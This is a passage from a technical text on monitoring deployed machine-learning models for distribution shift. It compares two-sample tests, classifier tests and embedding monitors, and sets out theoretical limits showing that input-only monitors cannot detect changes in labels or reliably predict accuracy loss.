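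The choice of kernel determines which changes the test can detect. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, compares kernels on two distributions that occupy alternate corners of a cube, much like the earlier example with even and odd numbers of yeses. The two distributions have the same average, and the kernels that come closest to comparing averages lose power first as the dimension grows. By 16 dimensions, each distribution covers 32,768 corners, and no kernel in the experiment can detect the difference from samples of 100. *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Inference via Marginal Likelihood-Ratio Rank Statistics* (2026) cites earlier work showing that kernel tests can lose power in high dimensions even when the distributions remain about equally distinct in information-theoretic terms.

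A classifier test works in three steps:

1. Mix equal numbers of production and reference inputs, and divide the mixture into two halves.
2. Train a classifier on one half to tell which window each input came from.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other half, and raise an alarm if it is too far above 50% to be chance.

This test uses the same kind of classifier as the density-ratio method for estimating KL, but needs only its accuracy. For the farm, the best classifier assigns a photograph to production if the animal and background don't match. It is right for 50% of production photographs and 90% of reference ones, or 70% overall. With 100 photographs held out for testing, an accuracy of 59% is enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level, so the test has a power of over 99%. A classifier that only adds up separate scores for the animal and the background cannot represent a mismatch, and would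 do no better than chance. Training the classifier also uses up half of the data, which is a serious drawback when the windows are small.

Computing time can also matter. MMD compares every input with every other, so doubling the size of both windows quadruples its running time. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, propose a faster test that counts how many reference inputs have another reference input as their nearest neighbour. With 100 inputs in each window and no change, about half should. In their timings on vectors of 128 and 1,024 numbers, the test's running time grew much more slowly with sample size than MMD's, and MMD ran out of memory at smaller sample sizes.

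### Early comparisons on images

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many combinations of compression and testing on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating and zooming images, removing examples of one class, and making small changes designed to fool the model. They varied the strength of most shifts and applied them to 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. They ran the tests on between 10 and 10,000 production images at a 5% significance level and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

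They tested the compressed images in two ways, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each number separately, using a Bonferroni correction, and with MMD. They limited MMD to at most 1,000 production images because it is computationally demanding. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that some of the combinations detected.

| Compression and test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
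|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, separate tests on pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components, separate tests | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Model's probabilities, separate tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Model's predicted labels, chi-squared test | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| None, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Untrained neural network, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Classifier test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

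The model's predicted probabilities worked best overall, much better than its predicted labels. The classifier test did badly on small samples but largely caught up on larger ones.

Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that separate tests with a Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD. This may be because the shifts they simulated, such as noise, rotation and missing classes, usually change individual numbers as well as the relations between them. None changed only the dependence between features, as the farm's shift does. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a shift that disappears under compression is easy to construct, but they expect such shifts to be very rare unless someone creates them deliberately. However, the farm's shift only requires a model that relies on the background, and nobody has to create it deliberately.

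Detection rates also varied widely between shifts, which the averages do not show. With 100 images, the tests on the model's probabilities detected 67% of medium rotations, translations and zooms, but only 7% of the cases with missing examples of one class. With 10,000 images, these rates rose to 100% and 70%. When a shift affected only 10% of images, the tests on 100 images detected it 25% of the time, compared with 64% when it affected all of them.

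The study also detected a shift that nobody had introduced, between the standard MNIST training and test sets, which are supposed to be split at random. Many of the most unusual test images were sixes, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. A test comparing the training and test sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### Aerial photographs and recorded speech

Recent monitors for images and sound mostly work on embeddings. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested three open-source libraries on aerial photographs, with drones in mind. They trained classifiers on one collection of scenes and applied them to two others. On the harder of the two, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard neural network, fell from 98.2% to 84.4%, and that of the larger ViT-B/16 fell from 98.8% to 91.5%.

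One study took the embeddings from just before the model's final layer and compared windows of 16, 32 and 64 images with the reference data. Larger windows generally detected the shift more often. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions, detected the shift at high rates even with 16 images. A detector based on the Hellinger distance, which measures the gap between two histograms, rarely raised an alarm on small windows.

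Almansour and Tonguz define the detection rate as the share of shifted windows that raised an alarm. Their main results omit the false-alarm rate on ordinary windows, so a detector may have scored well only because its threshold was low. The comparison is therefore more useful for judging running times than for judging which test is most powerful.

They also tried detectors that judge each image separately. Most took less than a millisecond per image, but they were much less reliable. At a setting that flagged 95% of shifted images, they also flagged between 83% and 88% of ordinary ones. Averaging the scores over a window would help, because an average varies less than a single score. If the scores are roughly normal, the best of these detectors separates shifted from ordinary images by about one standard deviation, which is about eight standard errors for an average over 64 images.

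That detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding lies from the average training embedding, in standard deviations along each direction. Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, applied the same distance to embeddings of 1,024 numbers, but the embeddings hardly varied in many directions, so small differences produced large distances. For example, if the standard deviation in one direction is 0.001, a recording only 0.01 from the average in that direction is ten standard deviations away. To reduce this effect, they replaced the estimated variances with a blend that gave 90% of the weight to a single common value, which makes most directions count almost equally.

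The monitor built by Prokeš and colleagues measures how far a recording is from the genuine training recordings and from the fake ones. It raises an alert if the recording is far from both groups or close to both. The limit for each group is the distance within which 95% of its training recordings fall. On test recordings from the same benchmarks as the training data, the monitor still raised alerts for 18% to 81% of recordings. Prokeš and colleagues explain that even within one benchmark, the test recordings differ from the training data because they contain new speakers and new methods of speech synthesis. Setting the limits on the training recordings probably added to the alerts, because a neural network often represents its training data more compactly than new data. Limits based on ordinary recordings not used for training would give a more realistic alert rate.

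### Prompts to language models

Text has no fixed set of features, so a monitor for prompts must first turn them into numbers. Recent systems use embeddings, groups of similar prompts, or labels that a language model assigns.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. They measured shifts with MAUVE, a score that other researchers had designed to compare machine-written with human text:

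1. Compute an embedding of each prompt, in this case from the same language model whose inputs are under study.
2. Group similar embeddings from both samples, and treat the groups as bins.
3. Compute the KL divergences of the two samples from mixtures of both, which keeps them finite.
4. Combine the results into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the samples match.

With 1,000 prompts on each side, random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 on average. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54, prompts from different groups of users 0.61, and prompts from different places, such as Paris and California, only 0.05. The random samples show how much of a score is due to chance, but they mix prompts from many users, whereas a few heavy users may account for many of the prompts from one city. Seegmiller and Preum found that heavy users tend to send variations on a template,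 so a few people's habits may explain part of the difference between places.

They also tried perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It barely changed when the prompts shifted, and was even slightly lower for prompts from different user groups than for random samples. They suggest that the model's original training covered so much text that few prompts were hard for it to predict. A team therefore cannot assume that shifted prompts will have higher perplexity.

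Microsoft monitors prompts to an assistant in its office software, which has hundreds of millions of users, without letting engineers read them. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which labels each prompt in 21 ways. A language model assigns 17 of the labels, such as the user's intent and tone, and software measures the other four, such as the number of words. The system then uses the Jensen–Shannon distance to compare each label's distribution in production with its distribution in a test set, and combines the results into a score out of 1.

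Because the score compares one kind of label at a time, it can't detect changes that affect only how labels are combined, just like the separate tests in the farm example. Levit and colleagues generated one artificial dataset by drawing each label independently, which can produce unlikely combinations, such as a legal document in a casual tone. It still scored 0.897 for similarity to production. A second dataset, which preserved the main dependencies between pairs of labels, scored only slightly higher, at 0.917. The system already counts how often each pair of labels occurs together, so Microsoft could also compare the 210 pairs without storing more data about users.

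If a language model labels the prompts, updating that model may change the share of prompts given each label even when the prompts have not changed. Updating an embedding model may likewise change the embeddings, so a team that replaces either model should also process the reference prompts again with the new one.

Grouping prompts by topic is simpler, but prompts on a new topic can be placed in an old group and go unnoticed. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes regrouping the prompts when the share that fits no existing group keeps rising, or when the Jensen–Shannon divergence between consecutive batches exceeds 0.05. The paper leaves testing these rules to future work. The 0.05 threshold seems high, since the shift in the bank's chatbot topics had a divergence of only 0.025. Comparing each batch only with the previous one is also likely to miss slow changes.

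All of these monitors fix their measure of change in advance. According to Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, a narrow measure detects the expected shift quickly but may miss others, while a broad one covers more shifts but is less sensitive to each. Their monitor instead learns its measure from the inputs as they arrive.

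This method extends the e-detectors described earlier. Before each new input, the monitor uses past inputs to choose a function that should give higher values after a change. For clinical notes, the function might record whether a note mentions a telephone consultation. The monitor then bets that the function's value on the next input will exceed its average on a calibration set, a sample of inputs from before any change. Because the monitor chooses the function before receiving the input, it can keep changing the function without biasing the test.

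Zhou and colleagues tested the method on three real collections of text or images, including data from an AI system that writes clinical notes. The adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level. When a shift affected only a few recognisable concepts, the fastest version used a language model to suggest which concepts to check. That version also identified what had changed, which a distance between embeddings does not. In the experiments, 30 calibration examples were enough to control the average run length, but the mathematical guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without limit.

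The guarantee also assumes that inputs are independent, but successive prompts in a conversation depend on each other. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests monitoring the distribution of each interaction given the ones before it. It also notes that a change may be in the documents a system retrieves or the tools it uses. A company that monitors only its users' messages would miss a faulty update to its document database, even though the retrieved documents are part of the model's input.

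## Changes that input monitoring cannot see or cannot judge

An input monitor cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) if the input distribution stays the same, whatever score, threshold or embedding it uses. It can detect a change in the input distribution, but its score poorly predicts how much the model's error has changed.

### When only the answers change

Take the earlier case of a lender whose borrowers default more often after interest rates rise, while the applications look the same. Let T be any quantity that the lender computes from a sequence of inputs. It could be a PSI, a p-value, the model's average confidence, or simply whether an alarm goes off. For any set of values A,

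Pr(T in A) = total probability of the input sequences for which T falls in A

The labels do not appear in this sum. If every sequence of inputs is as probable after the rise in rates as before it, the distribution of T does not change. A monitor that raised false alarms in 5% of windows still raises alarms in 5% of windows, so its power is no higher than its false-alarm rate. Collecting more inputs does not help, and neither does combining many statistics, because the combination is also computed from inputs.

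The proof requires the probabilities of whole sequences of inputs to stay the same, not just those of single inputs. If borrowers in trouble began to apply several times in a row, each application might look normal, but a monitor that compared neighbouring applications could detect the repetition. Outcomes can also affect later inputs, since a borrower who defaults on one loan has a worse credit history at the next application. A change in P(Y|X) may therefore eventually become detectable in the inputs, though by then the lender may have made many bad loans.

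Solozobov tested this case on 1.37 million loans from the US lender Lending Club, using four label-free monitors and a model trained on the 2008 loans. Flipping up to 25% of the later labels without changing the inputs left every monitor's reading the same. This result was guaranteed because the monitors never use labels, and Solozobov presents it as a check on the software.

In a more informative comparison from the same work, Solozobov added noise to three input features, once with the original labels and once with up to 20% of the labels flipped. The noise changed the monitor's readings identically in both cases, so a lender could not have told from the alarm whether the labels had changed too. Even without tampering, the monitor rated every year from 2011 onwards "critical", because the borrowers had changed since 2008. In a similar test on online payments, *Evidence Sufficiency Under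 Delayed Ground Truth* reports no detections in five windows, although label flips cut the recorded fraud rate from 3.6% to 0.2%.

A team that wants to detect such changes has to wait for labels. In *What Changed?* (2026), the detector for changes in P(Y|X) signalled at 1,300 samples with immediate labels, at 2,300 when labels came 1,000 samples late, and at 3,300 when they came 2,000 samples late. The delay did not affect the detection of changes in the inputs.

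### A limit on every label-free detector

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, gives a bound that also covers changes that do affect the inputs. It uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in share:

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation (TV) distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose a detector must decide whether some inputs come from before or after a change. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates in the two cases, is at most ½(1 + TV).

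In the phone example, where the share of applications from phones rises from 50% to 80%, TV is 0.3 for a single application, so no detector can exceed 65% balanced accuracy. The rule "a phone means a change" reaches this limit, since it is right 80% of the time after the change and 50% of the time before it. For windows of twenty applications, the TV between the distributions of whole windows is about 0.86, so the best possible balanced accuracy is 93%.

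The bound holds because the best detector assigns each possible window to whichever distribution makes it more probable, which gives a balanced accuracy of exactly ½(1 + TV). Identical windows always get the same score, so computing a score from the inputs never increases TV, though it can reduce TV by giving different windows the same score. If the input distribution doesn't change, TV is zero and the best detector is no better than a coin toss.

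Sanderink tested whether a second model, trained to predict the first model's error on each input, could reveal when the first model had stopped working. On CIFAR-10-C, a collection of artificially corrupted photographs, the average of these predictions over 10,000 images detected the shift with an AUROC of 0.955. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a changed case higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance.) When Sanderink changed the labels but not the images, the AUROC was exactly 0.500. For a model that ranks stocks, the averages detected bad days with an AUROC of only about 0.55. A CUSUM that used early returns, which are partial labels, had an AUROC of 0.796.

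### Changes in the inputs as dependence on time

Detecting a change in P(X) is a much easier problem. Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains*, proved that P(X) changes over time if and only if the input X and its arrival time T are dependent. If the distribution never changes, the arrival time carries no information about the input. A team can therefore look for drift with a general test of independence between X and T.

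The two-window monitor is a special case in which T has only two values, "reference" and "production". With windows of equal size, the mutual information between X and T, a standard measure of dependence, equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In the phone example it is 0.051 nats.

Comparing two windows reduces time to two values, which can hide a change. If a camera takes photographs day and night and both windows cover whole days, they contain the same mixture of light and dark images, and the divergence is zero. A test that uses the actual times would detect the daily cycle. *Towards Non-Parametric Drift Detection via Dynamic Adapting Window Independence Drift Detection (DAWIDD)* (Hinder, Artelt and Hammer, 2020) presents a detector built on this principle. A later survey, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), says that the detector's generality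 usually means it needs more data.

The survey calls a detector universally valid if it meets two conditions. Its false-alarm probability must fall below some limit after a fixed number of inputs, whatever the stream. On any stream that does drift, its probability of an alarm must exceed that limit once there is enough data. Independence tests can meet both conditions, but the amount of data needed to detect drift depends on the stream. According to Hinder and colleagues, 100 inputs may be sufficient for one stream and 10,000 too few for another. A team therefore cannot use this result to decide how long to wait before treating the absence of an alarm as evidence of no change.

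*On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) shows that no detector of changes in P(Y|X) is universally valid, even when every label is available. P(Y|X) stays the same exactly when the label Y and time T are independent given the input X. The most direct test would compare the labels of identical inputs at different times, but inputs such as photographs are almost never identical, so a detector has to compare similar ones instead. If their labels differ, the cause may be a change over time or a relation between input and label that varies sharply from one input to the next. Detecting concept drift therefore requires both labels and some assumption about how smooth that relation is.

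### The same inputs with different accuracy

A team may care less about what kind of shift has occurred than about the model's accuracy. Inputs alone cannot reveal that either.

In the flu example, the share of the clinic's patients with a fever rose from 26% to 38% because flu had become more common. Suppose instead that the same rise happened because a neighbouring clinic closed and sent over its feverish patients, and that the probability of flu was still 31% for patients with a fever and 3% for the rest. The table compares two simple models under the two explanations.

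| Situation | Patients with flu | Error of a model that always answers no | Error of a model that answers yes for a fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Winter, flu is more common (label shift) | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Winter, more feverish patients arrive (covariate shift) | 13% | 13% | 28% |

The inputs have the same distribution in both winter rows. Even with unlimited labelled data from autumn and unlimited inputs from winter, the clinic could not tell which row was true or which model was better.

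Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove the general result. Suppose a team knows the full distribution of the training data, the distribution of the new inputs, and some assumptions about the shift. It can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if these leave a single possible P(Y|X) for the new data. The proof for yes/no labels runs as follows:

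1. If only one P(Y|X) is possible, the team can use it to calculate any classifier's error.
2. If two are possible, call them A and B. They differ on some of the new inputs.
3. Choose a classifier that answers no on the inputs where A gives "yes" a higher probability than B does, and yes where A gives it a lower probability.
4. This classifier makes more errors under A than under B, so its accuracy depends on which one is true.

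The result concerns arbitrary classifiers and may not hold for particular ones. For example, a model that answers yes or no by tossing a fair coin is wrong half the time under any P(Y|X).

Garg and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two bell curves instead of fevers. They state that covariate shift and label shift give different errors for every classifier, but one term in their derivation has the wrong sign. In the clinic example, label shift gives the higher error for one model and the lower error for the other, so some mixture of the two models must have the same error under both shifts. A model that predicts yes for a random 68% of feverish patients is wrong about 23% of the time under either shift. The theorem still holds, because it requires only one classifier whose errors differ.

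Every method of estimating accuracy without labels, including the one that Garg and colleagues propose, depends on an assumption about the shift. If the team knows that the shift is a covariate shift, and the training data cover every kind of new input, it can estimate accuracy by reweighting the errors from the reference data to match the new inputs. It can do something similar if it knows that the shift is a label shift. But the clinic's data would fit either assumption, and if the team chose the wrong one, it would get the wrong row of the table.

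Two papers from 2026 reach similar conclusions about prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels meant to include the right one with a stated probability. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) considers methods that guarantee this probability for every possible P(Y|X) without new labels. To include the right label 90% of the time, such a method must in the worst case list at least 90% of all labels on average. With 100 possible diagnoses, it would list an average of at least 90, which is useless to a doctor. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) requires the guarantee to hold separately for each class. It constructs two situations with identical inputs, where the labels that the sets must include in one are spurious in the other.

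### Harmful changes that look like harmless ones

A monitor that ignores normal drift can also miss harmful changes in the inputs. Suppose the readings of a healthy temperature sensor drift by up to 0.1 degrees a day in either direction, and the monitor tolerates this. A fault then adds 0.2 degrees a day. If the normal drift is −0.1 degrees a day, the reading rises by 0.1 degrees a day, just as it could in a healthy sensor. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) proves more generally that if a monitor has to tolerate drift up to a certain speed, there are faults of up to twice that speed that no method can distinguish from normal drift.

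*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) finds a similar limit for detectors that flag individual unusual inputs. Suppose a detector may flag at most 5% of normal inputs, and 10% of the new data are outliers that resemble the most unusual 5% of normal inputs. The unusual region now contains 14.5% of all inputs, made up of the outliers and 5% of the remaining 90%. Without labels, the new data could also consist entirely of normal inputs whose distribution has drifted. To stay within the 5% limit in that case, the detector can flag only 5 of the 14.5 percentage points. If the outliers are real, it is therefore guaranteed to catch only about 34% of them. The old threshold would have caught them all, but if the normal inputs had drifted, it would have flagged 14.5% of normal inputs.

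### What covariate shift guarantees

If a team is willing to assume covariate shift, it gets a real guarantee. P(Y|X) is then fixed, so the model's expected loss on a given input, ℓ(x), is the same before and after the shift. If the loss is always between 0 and 1, as it is when each answer counts as right or wrong, then

change in error = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)] ℓ(x) ≤ TV

The error rises most if the model is always wrong on the inputs that became more common and always right on those that became rarer. The rise then equals the total increase in the share of the more common inputs, which is the total variation distance (TV). In the farm example, the model was right only when the animal matched the background, so a TV of 0.4 lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points. In the phone example, TV was 0.3, but the error rates for the two devices differed by only ten points, so the overall error changed by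 three points.

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a statement about KL divergence:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

It holds for either direction of the divergence.

| True KL divergence | Largest possible change in error |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 1 percentage point |
| 0.005 | 5 points |
| 0.02 | 10 points |
| 0.1 | 22 points |
| 0.5 | 50 points |
| 2 or more | 100 points (no guarantee) |

The guarantee is weak at the levels where teams usually set their thresholds. Since the smaller of the two KL divergences is at most half the PSI, the change in error is at most ½√PSI. This bound is 16 percentage points for a PSI of 0.10, the top of Lewis's "no action" band, and 25 points for a PSI of 0.25.

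A guarantee of one percentage point requires a KL divergence of 0.0002 or less. This is difficult to measure because, with ten bins and a fixed reference, chance alone produces an average reading of 0.0002 in a window of 22,500 inputs.

Some of the weakness comes from Pinsker's inequality rather than the shift. *The Price of Self-Calibration* compares Pinsker's bound with the exact total variation distance for normally distributed noise. For small shifts, the exact distance is about 80% of Pinsker's bound. For a shift of two standard deviations, where KL is 2, Pinsker's bound reaches 100 percentage points, while the exact distance limits the change to 68.

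The guarantee also concerns how much the model's error changes from its error on the reference distribution. A team has to measure this reference error on held-out data, because the error on the training examples usually underestimates it.

### Why a low reading is no guarantee

To use the guarantee, a team needs the true divergence between the complete inputs. A monitor usually measures something smaller, because it sorts the inputs into bins or compresses them first. Let S be whatever the monitor keeps of each input, such as its bin. The chain rule for KL divergence, which Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) uses in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, splits the true divergence in two:

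true KL = KL between the distributions of S + average KL between inputs with the same S

The KL divergence between two input distributions is the sum of two terms: the divergence between the distributions of S, the binned or compressed input, and the average divergence between the distributions of the full input given S. The monitor measures only the first term. Since neither term can be negative, binning and compression cannot increase the divergence, a result known as the data-processing inequality for KL.

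Suppose a lender puts all applicants under 30 into one bin, which holds 10% of applicants in both windows. In the training data, a tenth of the applicants in this bin were under 21, and now half are. The other bins have not changed, so the measured divergence for age is zero. Within the bin, the divergence is 0.511 nats, which adds 0.051 nats to the true divergence when weighted by the bin's 10% share. If the model errs on 60% of applicants under 21 and on 10% of those aged 21 to 29, the overall error rises by two percentage points. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the measured divergence of zero would wrongly imply that the error had not changed.

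Testing each feature separately misses changes in the relationships between features. An adversary who controls the inputs can also choose them so that a monitor's reading stays the same.

Keeping every detail does not solve the problem, because the team has only samples. Suppose the inputs have 20 yes/no features, which gives about a million possible combinations. The reference inputs come from a random half of these and the production inputs from the other half. TV is then 1, and a model could be right on every reference input and wrong on every production input. But with 200 inputs in each window, there is about a 93% chance that no combination occurs twice among all 400. In that case the samples look just like samples from two identical distributions spread over all the combinations.

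With 10,000 inputs in each window, a team could tell the difference, because identical distributions would produce about 95 matching pairs between the windows and the separate halves would produce none. This fits Hinder and colleagues' finding that any change in the inputs becomes detectable with enough data. Real shifts are seldom so irregular, and a smaller sample may be enough if similar inputs have similar error rates, but the monitor's reading cannot confirm that they do.

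### A high score without harm and a low score with it

Even an exact divergence can be misleading. Suppose a lender's model errs on 2% of salaried applicants and 12% of self-employed ones, and the share of salaried applicants rises from 50% to 90%. Another lender's model errs on 60% of recent immigrants, whose credit histories are short, and on 5% of everyone else, and the immigrants' share of applicants grows from 2% to 7%. If the error rates within each group stay the same, the first model's overall error rate falls from 7% to 3%, while the second's rises from 6.1% to about 8.9%. Yet the divergence between the old and new group shares is much larger at the first lender.

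| | More salaried applicants | More recent immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.879 | 0.065 |
| KL(production‖reference) | 0.368 | 0.039 |
| Largest rise in error under Pinsker's inequality | 43 points | 14 points |
| Error before | 7.0% | 6.1% |
| Error after | 3.0% | 8.9% |

The salaried applicants produce a PSI more than three times the highest customary cut-off, although the model now makes fewer than half as many errors. With the growth in immigrant applicants, errors have become 45% more common, but the PSI is in the "no action" band. Any PSI threshold low enough to flag the harmful shift would also flag the harmless one. The guarantee holds in both cases, but it only limits how bad a shift could be.

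*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a far larger harmless shift. The input and outcome are both normally distributed, and the average input moves by 20 standard deviations. The KL divergence between the old and new inputs is 200 nats, so an input monitor would raise an alarm almost immediately. But the relation between input and outcome has not changed, and the forecaster's prediction intervals remain valid and just as narrow as before. They remain valid because the forecaster uses the true relation, which holds for any input. A model fitted to data would have to extrapolate far beyond its training inputs, so a shift of that size would be alarming in practice.

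Small groups are a more common problem, because PSI depends on shares of the whole population. A group that starts at 2% of inputs can grow to 8.5% before the PSI reaches 0.10, and to 14% before it reaches 0.25.

If the lender monitors the group directly, with 1,000 applicants in each window, a significance test would flag the growth from 2% to 7%, but the customary bands would not. The test statistic is about 33, against a 5% threshold of 3.84. However, the lender has to know in advance that this group matters and record who belongs to it. If group membership is only loosely related to the features that the lender monitors, the change in those features may be too small to detect.

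Labels make it possible to search for badly affected groups, but small groups remain hard to detect. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents tests for finding subgroups in which a model has become worse, and reports that the tests lose power as the affected group's share shrinks. The user has to set the smallest group and the smallest change in accuracy worth detecting. The paper suggests that in healthcare even a change of 1% or 2% might matter. Under covariate shift, guaranteeing that accuracy changes by no more than 1% or 2% would require a true KL divergence of no more than 0.0002 or 0.0008, respectively.

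## How well alarms track real losses of accuracy

In experiments that measure both, alarms are only loosely connected to losses of accuracy. Input monitors miss simulated concept drift and often raise alarms over changes that barely affect the model. They can do better on real data, where the inputs and their relation to the answers sometimes change together.

### Simulated concept drift

Kentaro Oda's *What Changed?* (September 2026) compares detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 labelled examples, ten of each of four kinds. In two kinds, the rule that sets the labels changes after 10,000 examples but the inputs do not. In the third, only the inputs change, and in the fourth, nothing does. One of the detectors, modelled on D3, is a classifier test that uses only the inputs.

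This detector missed the rule change in all 20 streams. It found the covariate shift after 1,000 examples and raised no false alarms, so poor settings do not explain the misses. On one kind of stream, a model that Oda never retrained was 86.7% accurate, compared with 91.7% for a model retrained after alarms from a better detector. On the other kind, the figures were 60.4% and 86.2%.

Oda also tested four detectors that track the model's errors, including DDM and ADWIN. They raised alarms on the streams where only the inputs had changed, even those detectors that Oda could calibrate to avoid false alarms on unchanging streams. Oda counts these alarms as mistakes because they imply that the model needs retraining, and retraining raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. But a covariate shift can increase errors by bringing in harder inputs, so the alarms may have correctly signaled a loss of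 accuracy that retraining could not repair.

Oda's own monitor separates the two kinds of change with a pair of classifiers. Both classify examples as recent or reference, but one receives only the inputs and the other also receives the labels. If the second performs better, P(Y|X) has changed. The monitor identified the right kind of change in all 30 streams that contained a change. It raised no false alarms in 40 runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 9%. It needs labels, so it cannot replace an input monitor where labels come late.

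In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (May 2026), Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay simulated concept drift in more realistic data, using a simulator fitted to a survey of mental health among technology workers. The model they tested uses 22 features to predict whether a person has sought treatment, and it relies heavily on whether the person's mental health interferes with work. They weakened the link between this feature and treatment to half its original strength over 20 steps, drawing 500 simulated people at each step. They did not change the process that generated the inputs.

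The model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and its accuracy from 79% to 70%. Lafrance and colleagues ran three kinds of input monitor on the same data:

- The Jensen–Shannon divergence for the work-interference feature never exceeded 0.013, far below the alert threshold of 0.1.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on that feature never gave a p-value below 0.24.
- A monitor that measured how well five principal components could reconstruct the inputs never raised an alert.

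Other features did cause alerts. The highest Jensen–Shannon divergence among the 22 features exceeded 0.1 at 14 of the 21 steps, including the starting point. Lafrance and colleagues call these alerts sporadic and attribute them to sampling noise. The highest divergence had little to do with the drift, averaging 0.115 up to the halfway point and 0.128 after it.

But sampling noise alone would not produce alerts at two thirds of the steps. With 500 people per step, a feature with ten bins would have an average divergence below 0.005 by chance. The simulator may be part of the cause. The p-value for age was below 0.23 at every step, whereas p-values from matching distributions would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the simulated ages probably never quite matched those in the survey. A better reference sample or a higher threshold could have removed such alerts, but the team would then have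 received none while the model deteriorated.

Pure concept drift went undetected in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, which also tests mixed shifts, where both P(X) and P(Y|X) change. On about 590,000 online payments, the monitor detected both the mixed shifts and the covariate shifts in every window it checked. An input monitor can therefore reveal concept drift indirectly if the inputs change at the same time.

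### Real data streams

In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) found 61 papers on label-free detectors, but only ten proposed a suitable detector in enough detail to reproduce. They ran seven of these detectors on eleven streams of real data, including electricity prices and weather records.

The alarms could be checked directly on only one stream, INSECTS, because the others lack known change points with stable periods between them. INSECTS contains sensor recordings of insects at controlled temperatures, with five abrupt changes at known times. The table shows how each detector performed on it.

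| Detector | Changes missed, out of 5 | Average delay (inputs) | Inputs between false alarms | Best accuracy of a classifier restarted after each alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNDM | 0 | 146 | 4,927 | 66.5% |
| CSDDM | 0 | 220 | 2,328 | 66.4% |
| D3 | 3 | 92 | 20,664 | 65.6% |
| IBDD | 2 | 211 | 2,451 | 66.6% |
| OCDD | 1 | 340 | 3,348 | 65.4% |
| SPLL | 1 | 133 | 5,185 | 65.6% |
| UDetect | 1 | 248 | 1,446 | 65.7% |

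The detection figures are for the settings with the highest "mean time ratio". This is the time between false alarms divided by the average detection delay, multiplied by the share of changes detected. D3 scored 105 and BNDM came second with 34, but D3 missed three of the five changes and BNDM missed none. BNDM is therefore the better choice for a team that worries mainly about missed shifts. All of these figures are optimistic, because Lukats and colleagues chose each detector's best settings after seeing the results, which a team monitoring a live model cannot do.

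The accuracy column uses the settings that gave the highest accuracy. These accuracies hardly vary, although the mean time ratios range from 5 to 105, partly because the classifier kept learning from every labelled example, with or without alarms. Lukats and colleagues found that more frequent restarts generally raised accuracy up to a point, even when the alarms did not match real changes.

On a stream of photographed objects, the best classifier with a drift detector reached 81% accuracy. Predicting the same label as the previous example was right about 90% of the time, because examples with the same label mostly appear together in the stream. Accuracy favoured detectors that raised many alarms, whereas an alternative measure, the gain in accuracy divided by the number of alarms, favoured detectors that raised few.

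Later work has also questioned accuracy as a measure of detector quality. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026) cites an experiment by Bifet in which rebuilding a classifier at fixed intervals gave better results than every drift detector in the study. Komorniczak also compared eight direct measures of detection quality, using random change times and alarms. The correlations between the measures reached only about 0.5, so a detector can score well on one and badly on another.

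The detectors looked better on artificial data than on the insect recordings. Lukats and colleagues built two artificial streams, each with 30 abrupt changes that affected the inputs and labels together. At their best settings, BNDM and SPLL detected every change and raised at most one false alarm per stream. On the insect recordings, each raised a false alarm about every 5,000 inputs, and SPLL missed one change.

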